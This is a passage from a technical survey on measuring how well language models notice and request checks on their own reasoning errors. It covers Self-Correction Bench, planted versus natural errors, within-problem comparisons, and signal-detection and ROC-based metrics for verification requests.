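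*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between internal states and written output in models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. A probe of the internal states ranked a randomly chosen correct attempt above a randomly chosen wrong one 95% of the time, but the models' stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for correct attempts and 4.55 for wrong ones. The researchers could not use the internal signal to repair the errors. A model with low recall on a test of verification requests may therefore still carry information about its mistakes that does not affect what it writes.

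### Self-Correction Bench

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), the best-known test set of this kind, compares how a model reacts to the same error in its own reply and in a user's message. The comparison is meant to separate two reasons why a model might fail to correct an error. It may lack the knowledge to do so, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, a lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

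The benchmark has three datasets. SCLI5 contains 286 trivial questions, each with an obviously wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3 or "C" as the letter after A. GSM8K-SC contains 1,313 school mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions. GPT-4.1 introduced one mistake into each solution, in understanding the problem, planning or calculating, and a second model confirmed that the mistake led to a wrong answer. PRM800K-SC contains 448 solutions with mistakes that language models, not necessarily the one under test, had made naturally.

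Tsui tested 14 open models that do not write out long reasoning before they answer, including versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek-V3, Phi-4 and Mistral. Most commercial models do not allow the prefilling that the test requires. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each continuation reached the correct answer. The score is the "self-correction blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the same error in the user's message)

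The score is 1 if the model never recovers from errors in its own reply but can correct them in the user's message. It is 0 if the location makes no difference, and Tsui also assigns 0 when the model corrects nothing in the user's message. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, reached the right answer on 65.2% of GSM8K-SC items when the error was in the user's message but on only 1.9% when it was in the model's reply, so its blind spot is 1 − 1.9/65.2, or about 0.97.

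Averaged over the models and datasets, the blind spot was 64.5%. Tsui then added the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply and let the model continue. This cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The accuracies behind these figures, averaged over the 14 models, are as follows:

| Dataset | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
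|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot differs from one minus request recall because it measures final answers, which also depend on the verdict and the repair. The effect of "Wait" is still good evidence that the missing request was much of the problem, since the experimenter in effect made the request and the models could usually then reach the right verdict and repair the error. Tsui also counted words such as "wait", "but" and "however". On GSM8K-SC, the models used 179.5% more of them when the error was in the user's message than when it was in their own reply.

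Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so it cannot be used to measure a needless-request rate or to test whether "Wait" would lead the same models to abandon correct answers. Results from other models are somewhat reassuring on the second point. Von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after each of their edits on logic problems. When the edit inserted a correct step, the share of problems that the models solved in most of their continuations changed by only −0.04 to +0.57 percentage points. Those were reasoning models, which already check their work often, so the result may not apply to the 14 models in the benchmark.

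The comparison also has a confound. An error in the user's message comes before a new reply, while an error in the model's reply comes partway through one, so the design can't separate who wrote the error from where it appears, as Tsui acknowledges. In a further experiment, Tsui calculated the average difference between a model's activations in the two conditions and shifted the activations towards the user-message condition. This raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size had almost no effect. Something about the conversational role does seem to suppress correction, but the shift closed less than half of the gap.

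Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In four common datasets used to train models without long reasoning, the median example contained no correction words, compared with 30 and 170 in two datasets generated by reasoning models. The reasoning models in the study had small or negative blind spots. Tsui also used LoRA, a method that trains only a small number of added weights, to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning examples, and the model's blind spot shrank by 76.0%.

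Part of that reduction comes from the formula, because accuracy on errors in the user's message fell after fine-tuning, from 79.7% to 67.8% on SCLI5 and from 65.2% to 55.6% on GSM8K-SC. That drop alone would shrink the blind spot. Most of the improvement is real, however, because accuracy on errors in the model's own reply rose from 13.6% to 61.9% on SCLI5 and from 1.9% to 36.3% on GSM8K-SC.

The result seems to conflict with the work on iGSM, where LoRA could not teach correction to models trained only on error-free solutions. A likely explanation is that Llama's general training text, unlike the iGSM training data, included people correcting themselves, so fine-tuning only had to make the model use an existing skill more often.

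Finally, Tsui tested three smaller models on errors that they had made themselves and had not corrected. Because Tsui selected only uncorrected errors, accuracy with the error in the model's reply is zero by construction, and the blind spot formula is uninformative. Instead, Tsui moved each error into a user's message and counted how often the model then reached the right answer. The models did so in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the problems. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. It is slightly too high for a minimum, because a second attempt at a problem sometimes succeeds by luck. Giving the models the problems without the faulty solutions would have shown how often this happens. The sample also leaves out every error that the models caught unprompted, so it cannot be used to calculate recall.

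## Testing on the model's own errors

A model could request checks on most planted errors but on few of its own. When it makes an error itself, the process that wrote the wrong step also determines whether that step looks right, whereas a planted error comes from outside the process that produced the rest of the solution.

Suppose one clause of a contract requires two weeks' notice, and another page defines a week as five days. A model that sees only the clause will answer 14 days instead of 10, and will answer 14 again if it rereads the clause. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested three language models on multiple-choice questions that depend on definitions like this. The models often repeated the same wrong answer, and neither the repetition nor their stated confidence was a reliable sign of the error. Adding the definition fixed most of the errors on synthetic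 questions but only about half of those on real contracts.

Studies of verdicts give some evidence that models are worse at spotting their own errors than other models' errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each judge saw wrong answers from six models, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still consistently higher when the judge had written it.

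Results on mathematical proofs are more mixed. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro detected errors least often in its own proofs, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs. Some errors seem to be hard for any judge. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models and found that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect. If so, a model's remaining errors may become harder to spot as it improves, while errors planted by a program stay as easy to spot as before.

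### Planted and natural errors in one experiment

All of these studies told the models to judge an answer. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) instead measured whether a model reacts unprompted to an error in the middle of its work. The researchers asked whether models could learn to recover from planted mistakes without reinforcement learning. They borrowed the idea from self-driving cars, whose developers had shifted the camera at random during training so that the system learned to steer back into its lane.

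The experiments used three small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, gemma-3-1B-it and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The two tasks were multiplying two 4-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. The Sudoku puzzles were limited to those that a player can solve by repeatedly finding a cell with only one possible number.

The researchers trained two versions of each model for each task. The clean version learned only from correct step-by-step solutions. The error-trained version learned from a mix in which 80% of the solutions were correct and 20% contained one to four planted errors at random positions. For example, one step in computing 1234 × 5678 is 9872 + 86380 = 96252. A planted error would change the result to 106252, as if the model had carried an extra 1, and the solution would then continue with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct addition.

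Training normally makes a model more likely to write whatever its examples contain, which here would include the mistakes. The researchers prevented this with a loss mask, which excludes chosen words from the training target. The model could still read the wrong step and learn what should come after it, but it was not trained to write that step.

The researchers chose the errors after looking at the mistakes that cleanly trained models made. In multiplication, half of the errors planted in addition steps were missing or extra carries. The rest changed one or two digits or added a small random number. In Sudoku, half were invalid moves and half put a number in a cell that still had other possibilities.

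In the test, the error-trained model continued a solution that had been cut off immediately after its first wrong step. The model counted as recognising the error if its next step was "Ah! I made a mistake", and as correcting it if the step after that was right. Some solutions contained planted errors, and others contained natural errors, which the clean version of the same model had made while solving problems.

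| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Qwen2.5 kept most of its ability to recognise errors in multiplication, but its correction rate fell from 99% to 40%. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the original mistake a quarter of the time.

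The researchers tested whether the result arose because the planted errors were of the wrong kind. They took 100 solutions with natural multiplication errors from each model and generated 10,000 planted errors at the point where each solution went wrong. At least one planted error matched the natural one exactly in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 96.0% for Llama-3.2 and 99.0% for gemma-3. In about 70% of Qwen2.5's cases, each planted error had a more than 15% chance of matching the natural one exactly, so not all the matches were rare flukes.

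Wu and colleagues measured this coverage only for multiplication, so they can't rule out a poor match as the cause of the largest drop, which was in Sudoku. The best evidence that coverage is not enough comes from multiplication, where gemma-3 dropped from 83% to 20% even though 99% of its natural errors had an exact match.

The natural errors also came from the clean version, not the error-trained version being tested. The two versions started from the same model and probably make similar mistakes, but the tested version might have got some of those steps right. Its recognition rate could be even lower on its own errors.

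The researchers did not grade needless corrections, so the experiment gives no needless-request rate or precision. The tested models missed many natural errors, so they did not announce a mistake after every step, but we don't know how often they would have announced one after a correct step. The researchers could have measured this by cutting off correct solutions at similar points as a control.

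Recognition is also narrower than request recall, because the error-trained model had to announce the mistake in its next step. A model that finished the multiplication and then asked to check it would not count. Like the "go back" marker in iGSM, the announcement also asserts that there is a mistake, so a model that only wrote "let me check that" would not count either.

The models were small and their fine-tuning used no reinforcement learning, so the percentages may not hold for large reasoning models. Wu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning works better because it trains a model on its own errors. This explanation is plausible, but they did not train a model this way for comparison.

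### Why covering the errors is not enough

The context of an error matters as well as its kind. Suppose a model handles a certain type of carry correctly in 95 out of 100 additions and gets it wrong in the other five. A program then plants the same carry error in all 100. If the model flags a step whenever it would have written something different, it catches 95 of the planted errors. It misses the other five, which are the errors it makes on its own, because it would have written the same wrong number. Coverage is still 100%, since the planted set includes all of the model's own errors.

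This account is simplified, but it fits the finding that the models often repeated a mistake after announcing it. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model still assigned the highest probability to the original wrong step. They also considered whether the models failed because checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it, but the Sudoku results make this explanation less convincing. Checking a Sudoku move only requires comparing it with the other numbers on the board, yet Qwen2.5's recognition rate fell further in Sudoku than in multiplication.

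Training on planted errors improved accuracy on multiplication by less than five percentage points. On Sudoku, accuracy rose by about ten points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 and did not improve for gemma-3. On iGSM, training from scratch succeeded in teaching correction, but an attempt to add it with LoRA failed. The small gains on multiplication and Sudoku are closer to the LoRA result.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models often recover from errors that another model inserted into their reasoning, but notes that these errors may have been artificially easy to recover from. It suggests inserting wrong steps to which the tested model itself assigns a high probability. These would be closer to the model's own errors, and the researcher would still know where they are.

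*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a model may catch random errors very well and still accept those that the model it is checking tends to make. It concludes that researchers must measure such blind spots on the checked model's own errors. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) applies a similar argument to training. Because a model's errors change as it learns, correction examples prepared in advance become outdated, so the method generates errors during training. However, it deals with failed tool calls, such as timeouts and invalid inputs, which are usually visible to the agent, unlike a wrong carry in arithmetic.

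*VeriHarness* (2026) explains how a model can still catch its earlier mistakes if the check gives it something new, such as a conflicting answer from another attempt, a narrower question or a fact looked up in a source. Asking for such a check can be worthwhile even if the model sees nothing wrong with its answer, but the error stays unchecked if nothing prompts the model to ask.

### Comparing attempts at the same problem

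To test a model on its own errors, researchers can give it each problem many times, with some randomness in its output, so that it gets some attempts right and others wrong. They then grade the candidate answer from each attempt as it stood before any check, and record whether the model requested a check.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues used a similar procedure to collect solutions for their judges. They sampled 64 attempts per problem from each model and graded them with a program, then used a language model to recover correct answers that the program had rejected. From these they selected eight attempts per problem, four right and four wrong where possible. A study of verification requests can use the original attempts directly, because it is about what the model did at the time. A balanced subset is still useful if people have to label the requests by hand.

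Pooling attempts from different problems into one two-by-two table can be badly misleading. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard problem, of which 80 are wrong, and 100 at an easy problem, of which 10 are wrong. Model A always requests a check on the hard problem and never on the easy one. In the pooled table, it requests checks on 80 of the 90 wrong attempts and only 20 of the 110 correct ones, even though its requests depend only on the problem. Model B makes fewer requests, but within each problem they depend more on whether the attempt is wrong.

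| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problem: requests on wrong attempts | 80 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Hard problem: requests on right attempts | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Easy problem: requests on wrong attempts | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Easy problem: requests on right attempts | 0 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Pooled recall | 89% | 73% |
| Pooled precision | 80% | 82.5% |

Model A has higher recall and nearly the same precision, but its requests don't distinguish its wrong attempts from its right ones. It requests a check on every attempt at the hard problem and on none at the easy problem. Model B requests a check on 75% of its wrong attempts and 25% of its right ones at the hard problem, and on 60% and 10% at the easy problem. On both problems, its request rate is 50 percentage points higher for wrong attempts.

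The within-problem comparison is the average of that difference across problems. Problem difficulty can't produce the difference, because both sets of attempts are at the same problem.

The method has a precedent in research on confidence. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) takes pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, and counts how often the right one has the higher confidence. We can score requests in the same way by giving one point if the model requested a check only on the wrong attempt, and half a point if it requested a check on both or neither. The average score is then

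½ + ½ × (request rate on wrong attempts − request rate on right attempts).

Model A scores 0.5 on both problems, which is what random requests would score, and Model B scores 0.75.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, show how large the difficulty effect can be in real data. They studied five reasoning models on two sets of AIME problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They measured the models' certainty rather than their requests for verification. Certainty here means how strongly a model favours its top choices for the next word, averaged over the whole response.

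When all questions were pooled, a right response had higher certainty than a wrong one about 80% of the time. When both responses were to the same question, this fell to about 58%, where 50% is chance. Pooling hid this weakness because about 99% of the pairs of right and wrong responses came from different questions.

The first 1,000 or so tokens (words or pieces of words) of a response already indicated which questions a model was likely to get right, but certainty that early was close to useless for telling right responses from wrong ones. Certainty near the end distinguished them better. If requests for verification follow a similar pattern, a request in a model's opening lines is more likely to reflect the question's difficulty than a mistake in the response.

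A model's requests for verification may also depend on the type of question rather than on whether its reasoning is wrong. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) warns that a system trained to predict a model's false answers may only learn to recognise subjects where the model often fails. Similarly, a model that requests a check on every legal question could appear to recognise its own errors if the test set also contained many easy arithmetic questions. The within-problem comparison removes this effect too.

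### What the comparison leaves out

A problem can contribute only if the model gets it right in some attempts and wrong in others. In the study by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, this was true of 865 of the 1,290 combinations of model and question, so about a third dropped out. If a model gets a problem wrong 2% of the time, 64 attempts would produce only 1.3 wrong ones on average, too few to estimate the request rate on wrong attempts reliably. Researchers can sample more attempts at such problems or give them less weight in the average.

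Losing the problems that a model always gets wrong is more serious, because they may include its most persistent misconceptions. If the model reads "week" as seven days in every attempt, there is no correct attempt to compare with. Researchers should report the request rate on these problems separately. A low rate would mean that the model rarely asks for verification where it always fails, but a high rate would be harder to interpret, since the model might just be responding to the problems' difficulty.

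Repeated attempts are also slow for agents, which may take hours on one task. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, use only one attempt per task. They tested four models on nine benchmarks, including programming and other agent tasks. For each model, they grouped tasks by how many of the other three models had solved them, and compared right and wrong attempts only within a group.

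The models' stated confidence still separated right from wrong attempts fairly well within groups. The right attempt had the higher confidence in 73.6% of comparisons, counting ties as half, compared with 76.5% without grouping. This is more encouraging than the certainty results but doesn't contradict them. The groups distinguish only four levels of difficulty, and a task that is easy for other models may be hard for the one being tested. A model could therefore still score well within a group by recognising which tasks are hard for it.

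Some tasks also make failure obvious. The within-group figure was 90.9% on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks where failure is partly visible in the record of the attempt. It was 70.4% on AppWorld, where an agent operates everyday apps and a failed attempt usually looks normal. The AppWorld figure better indicates whether an agent would request a check when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

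### When asking by difficulty is useful

Model A can't recognise its own errors, but its requests are still useful. It asks for checks on 100 of 200 attempts, including 80 of the 90 wrong ones. 100 random requests would cover about 45 of them. Sending the hard tasks for checking is sensible when checks are scarce and the tasks vary widely in difficulty.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues used early certainty to decide how many times a model should attempt each question, with more attempts where certainty was low. The models generated 82.4% less text than when they always made 256 attempts and took the most common answer, and accuracy fell only from 78.71% to 78.44%. Giving more weight to answers with high certainty near the end raised accuracy to 79.54%. The savings came from using early certainty as information about the question, though it did little to show which attempt was right.

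Requests based on difficulty don't help in choosing between several attempts at one task, or when all the tasks are about equally hard. They also leave errors on easy tasks unchecked, such as the 10 wrong attempts that Model A never asked about. These may be the most dangerous errors, because people are less likely to look closely at an answer to an easy question. A program that estimates difficulty from the question alone could make the same requests as Model A, so Model A's requests are weak evidence that it can recognise its own errors.

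Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that judges were more likely to reject correct solutions when the problems were harder, but how often they rejected wrong solutions did not vary predictably with difficulty. If requests for verification follow the same pattern, a harder test set would raise the needless-request rate without improving recall.

### Reporting planted and own errors together

Planted errors are still useful for testing whether a model lacks the knowledge to correct an error or has it but fails to use it, as in Self-Correction Bench. But Tsui cautions that the benchmark's average blind spot results from this design and does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in practice.

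An evaluation should report results for planted errors and for the model's own errors side by side, using the same problems and the same method of detecting requests. For planted errors, it should give the request rates on the faulty solutions and on the same solutions without the error. For the model's own errors, it should give the rates on wrong and right attempts at the same problem. It should also give pooled recall and precision on ordinary attempts, because these measure how well the requests would work in practice.

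If a model requests checks on 90% of planted errors and 5% of clean twins, but on 20% of its own wrong attempts and 15% of its right ones, it can react to errors but rarely reacts to its own. If a model does better on its own errors than on planted ones, the researchers should check whether the style of the planted solutions discouraged it from asking.

An intermediate test can help explain a gap between the two. Researchers can take the tested model's own attempts, cut each one just after its first error, as Wu and colleagues did, and have the model continue several times. This gives the model several chances to request a check on each error it really made, at a known position. The test must include errors that the model caught in the original attempt, which Tsui's sample left out, as well as those it missed. Correct attempts at the same problems, cut at similar points, would give the rate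 of needless requests.

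## Computing and reading the scores

The model in the running example has a recall of 45%, a precision of 60% and a needless-request rate of 7.5%. Researchers usually combine such rates into one number to rank models. Common methods can rank the same two models in opposite orders, mainly because some of the numbers depend on how often a model is wrong.

### Four summaries of the same table

The table compares the example with two models whose requests don't depend on whether they made an error. One makes the same number of requests, 150, at random, and the other requests verification every time.

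| Summary | Calculation | Example | Random requests | Always asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | precision ÷ error rate | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rate difference | recall − needless-request rate | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi | (*ad* − *bc*) ÷ √(product of the two row totals and two column totals) | 0.42 | 0 | undefined |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

A lift of 3.0 means that the model's requests are three times as likely to fall on a wrong candidate as randomly placed requests. The rate difference, also known as Youden's index, is the model's request rate on wrong candidates minus its request rate on right ones. Some papers instead report balanced accuracy, which is ½ + ½ × the rate difference (0.69 here).

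Phi is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here whether the candidate was wrong and whether the model asked for verification. It reaches 1 only if the requests match the errors exactly, so a model that makes 150 requests and 200 errors can't score above 0.84, even if every request falls on an error. A partial correlation also adjusts for other variables. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), in which models either answer a question or hand it over, uses partial correlations to measure how surface signs of difficulty affect that choice after controlling for correctness.

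F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. It leaves out cell *d*, the 740 right candidates on which the model did not ask for verification. As a result, a model with no information about its errors doesn't score zero, and its score changes with the error rate.

### The effect of the error rate

If *e* is the error rate, then

precision = (recall × *e*) ÷ (recall × *e* + needless-request rate × (1 − *e*)).

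Precision therefore depends on the error rate, both on ordinary problems and on planted sets. In the next table, recall stays at 45% and the needless-request rate stays at 7.5%.

| Error rate | Precision | Lift | Rate difference | Phi | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 1.7 | 0.375 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 0.375 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 2% | 11% | 5.5 | 0.375 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

At an error rate of 2%, 1,000 attempts contain 20 wrong candidates and 980 right ones. The model asks for verification on about 9 of the wrong ones and about 74 of the right ones, so most of its requests are needless, although it rarely asks when it is right. Precision can therefore fall when a developer halves a model's error rate, even if the model is no worse at noticing its mistakes. Lift has the opposite bias and makes a model that solves problems more accurately look better at asking.

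The rate difference doesn't have this problem as long as the two rates stay the same. They may change, though, because the errors a stronger model still makes may be harder to notice. It is therefore best to publish recall, the needless-request rate and the error rate together. Readers can calculate every other summary from these three, including the precision to expect at their own error rate.

Always asking, like random asking, has a precision equal to the error rate, *e*. Its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2*e* ÷ (1 + *e*), or 0.75 at an error rate of 60%. At that error rate, the example's policy has a precision of 90% and a recall of 45%, so its F1 is only 0.60. A model that always asks therefore gets a higher F1, even though it doesn't distinguish wrong reasoning from right. With the example's two rates, this happens whenever the error rate is above about 41%, and such error rates are common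 on difficult benchmarks. An F1 score for requests is therefore of little use without the F1 for always asking as a comparison.

### Ability to tell, and readiness to ask

Two models can be equally good at telling wrong candidates from right ones but have very different recall, because one asks for verification at the slightest doubt and the other only when its doubt is strong. Signal detection theory separates a model's ability to tell candidates apart from its readiness to ask. It assumes that each candidate produces some amount of doubt, that wrong candidates produce more on average, and that the model asks whenever the doubt exceeds a threshold.

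The sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the average doubt on wrong candidates and on right ones, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. If both kinds of doubt follow normal curves with the same spread, the two rates are enough to calculate them:

*d′* = *z*(recall) − *z*(needless-request rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(recall) + *z*(needless-request rate)]

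Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. In the example, *z*(0.45) is −0.13 and *z*(0.075) is −1.44, so *d′* is 1.31 and *c* is 0.78. A positive *c* means that the model is reluctant to ask. Moving the threshold while keeping *d′* at 1.31 gives the following results at an error rate of 20%:

| Readiness to ask | Recall | Needless-request rate | Precision | Rate difference |
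|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant (*c* = 0.78) | 45% | 7.5% | 60% | 0.375 |
| Neutral (*c* = 0) | 74% | 26% | 42% | 0.49 |
| Eager (*c* = −0.78) | 92.5% | 55% | 30% | 0.375 |

Recall doubles from the top row to the bottom row, although the model is no better at detecting its errors. Even the rate difference changes with the threshold.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, applied this measure to yes-or-no self-reports. They put trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset to each model and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. A "No" resembles a verification request, though it isn't one, because the model gave it on instruction and without seeing its own answer. Their published percentages are enough to work out the equivalents of the rates used here:

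| | GPT 5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 14.8% | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| "No" when the answer was wrong (recall) | 23% | 12% | 48% |
| "No" when the answer was right (needless) | 5% | 3% | 16% |
| Share of "No" replies with a wrong answer (precision) | 46% | 23% | 18% |
| *d′* | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| *c* | 1.21 | 1.54 | 0.54 |

GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about equally well, but Claude's recall was twice as high and its precision less than half as high. Part of the precision gap comes from Claude's lower error rate. If Claude had made errors as often as GPT 5.2 and still replied "No" to the same shares of its right and wrong answers, its precision would have been about 34% instead of 18%. The rest of the gap comes from Claude replying "No" more readily.

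How often self-reports match the truth is as misleading a measure here as it was for OLMo 2. Park and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash's self-reports matched the truth most often, on 90.71% of questions, although its *d′* was the lowest. Replying "Yes" every time would have matched the truth on 92.68% of questions.

Studies of tool use find the same separation. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small open models on When2Call, which tests whether a model calls a tool only when it should. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma rarely called the tool and Phi called it on most examples. *AgentAbstain* (2026) measures whether agents hold back from tasks they should not carry out. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, *d′* hardly changed (1.27 to 1.32), while *c* rose from 0.49 to 0.76, so the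 newer generation was less ready to hold back. Someone who saw only the lower rate of holding back could have concluded that the newer models were worse at recognising such tasks.

Developers can also move the threshold deliberately. Dong and colleagues added a fixed direction to the internal activations of Mistral-Small-24B. This raised its rate of tool calls on When2Call from 37% to 55% and lowered *c* from 0.39 to −0.13, while accuracy fell by about three points. In a related experiment, they moved the threshold of four models by further training and found no significant change in sensitivity (*d′*). An increase in recall after training is therefore weak evidence of better self-knowledge unless *d′* has also risen.

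The criterion *c* is hard to compare across test sets. If the mistakes in one set are more obvious than those in another, recall rises and *c* falls, even though the model's threshold is the same. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by building questions with a calculated amount of evidence for acting, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room, and locating each model's threshold on that common scale. Mistakes in reasoning are much harder to place on such a scale, so it is safer to compare *c* only between models tested on the same problems.

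A question's wording can also make a model look reluctant. Dong and colleagues reversed some of their questions, so that "No" meant acting. In 4 of the 16 models they tested this way, the apparent reluctance was mostly a preference for the word "No". An experimenter who asks a model directly whether its work needs checking should therefore ask both the original question and a reversed version.

### A yes-or-no request and a graded confidence score

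A request either happens or doesn't, so a set of trajectories gives one recall and one needless-request rate. If the model attaches a confidence score to every answer, the researcher can choose any threshold and count the answers below it as requests. Plotting recall against the needless-request rate for every threshold gives a type-2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It is called "type 2" because the model is judging its own answer, whereas a type-1 judgement is about the task itself.

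The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For yes-or-no requests, the curve has only one measured point. Joining that point to the corners with straight lines gives the example an area of 0.69, the same as its balanced accuracy. Drawing the smooth curve that the normal distributions imply gives 0.82. These figures differ only because they assume different curve shapes, so an area calculated from requests should not be compared with one calculated from confidence scores.

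Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tested part of that assumption by giving four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters factual questions at several settings of randomness, 224,000 attempts in all. Confidence was the average log-probability of the words in each answer. At a standard setting on TriviaQA, the areas ranged from 0.760 to 0.847. The normal curves fitted well, but the spread for wrong answers ranged from 0.78 to 1.18 times the spread for right ones. When the spreads differ, the simple *d′* changes as the threshold moves, and one pair of rates is not enough to detect this.

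Graded scores also let a researcher set the number of requests. When Cacioli kept only the more confident half of Llama-3-Base's answers, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0%. If a system sent the less confident half for checking, its recall would be about 75% and its needless-request rate about 23%. The same rule on Gemma-2 would give a recall of about 73% but a needless-request rate of about 36%. These figures come from applying a rule to the models' outputs, so they don't show that either model would request the checks itself.

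A model may have useful information about its errors but use it poorly when deciding whether to ask for help. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence and requests for help separately in seven open models on multiple-choice questions. All seven asked an expert more often when their confidence was low. When there was no penalty for waiting for the expert's reply (some conditions also carried a fixed penalty), they asked on 38.3% to 97.9% of the questions in their least confident tenth and 0% to 52.0% in their most confident tenth. When waiting carried a penalty of 0.1 points, a tenth of what a correct answer earned, Qwen3-32B still asked on 83.9% of the questions on which it was most confident. Its confidence was reasonably well calibrated, so a rule based on that confidence would have chosen when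 to ask much better than the model did.

### Correcting for ability at the task

The area under the curve tends to rise when the task gets easier for the model, because information that helps a model choose the right answer also helps it judge whether the choice was right. Psychologists correct for this with meta-*d′*, the *d′* on the task that an ideal judge, using all the available information, would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-*d′* by the actual *d′* on the task gives the M-ratio. A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings reflect all the information behind the answers, and 0.5 means they reflect about half.

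Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, used the measure on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences on the first task and 10,000 on each of the others.

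The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's ratings left out some of the available information. GPT-5's M-ratios on the three tasks were 0.86, 0.87 and 0.83, with no significant difference between them. Its areas were 0.87, 0.73 and 0.77. The area was larger on the first task mostly because GPT-5 was better at that task, rather than better at assessing itself. DeepSeek's ratings on positive and negative sentences had a larger area than Mistral's on speech and writing (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77), so the two measures ranked these results in opposite orders.

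Meta-*d′* is of limited use for verification requests because it requires a task with two possible answers, which mathematics problems and programming tasks don't have. Researchers sometimes treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two options, but Cacioli shows that the numerator and denominator of the M-ratio then come from the same table, which pushes the ratio close to 1 whatever the model does. Servajean and Servajean note that even on suitable tasks, the M-ratio is not completely independent of ability or of a general tendency towards high or low confidence.

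Cacioli's alternative works for any task. It is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence score removes, using the standard definitions from information theory:

information share = mutual information between correctness and confidence ÷ entropy of correctness

The four models scored between 0.151 and 0.300 on TriviaQA. The same formula works for requests if "asked" or "did not ask" replaces the confidence score. In the running example, knowing whether the model asked removes about 14% of the uncertainty about whether the candidate was wrong. A yes-or-no request will usually score lower than graded confidence from the same model, because reducing confidence to two values discards information.

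### Tracing a curve by changing the price

A model that only asks or doesn't ask can still yield more than one point on the curve if the experimenter varies the penalty for asking. The experimenter runs the same problems several times and tells the model a different penalty each time, for instance 0, 0.1 or 0.5 off its score per request. Each penalty gives one point, made up of a recall and a needless-request rate. A model that responds to the penalty should ask about nearly everything when it is zero and only about its most doubtful candidates when it is high. The model would move from the "eager" row of the earlier table towards the "reluctant" one, and the points would trace its curve. The experimenter should use the same candidates for every penalty, so that the model's answers don't change along with its requests.

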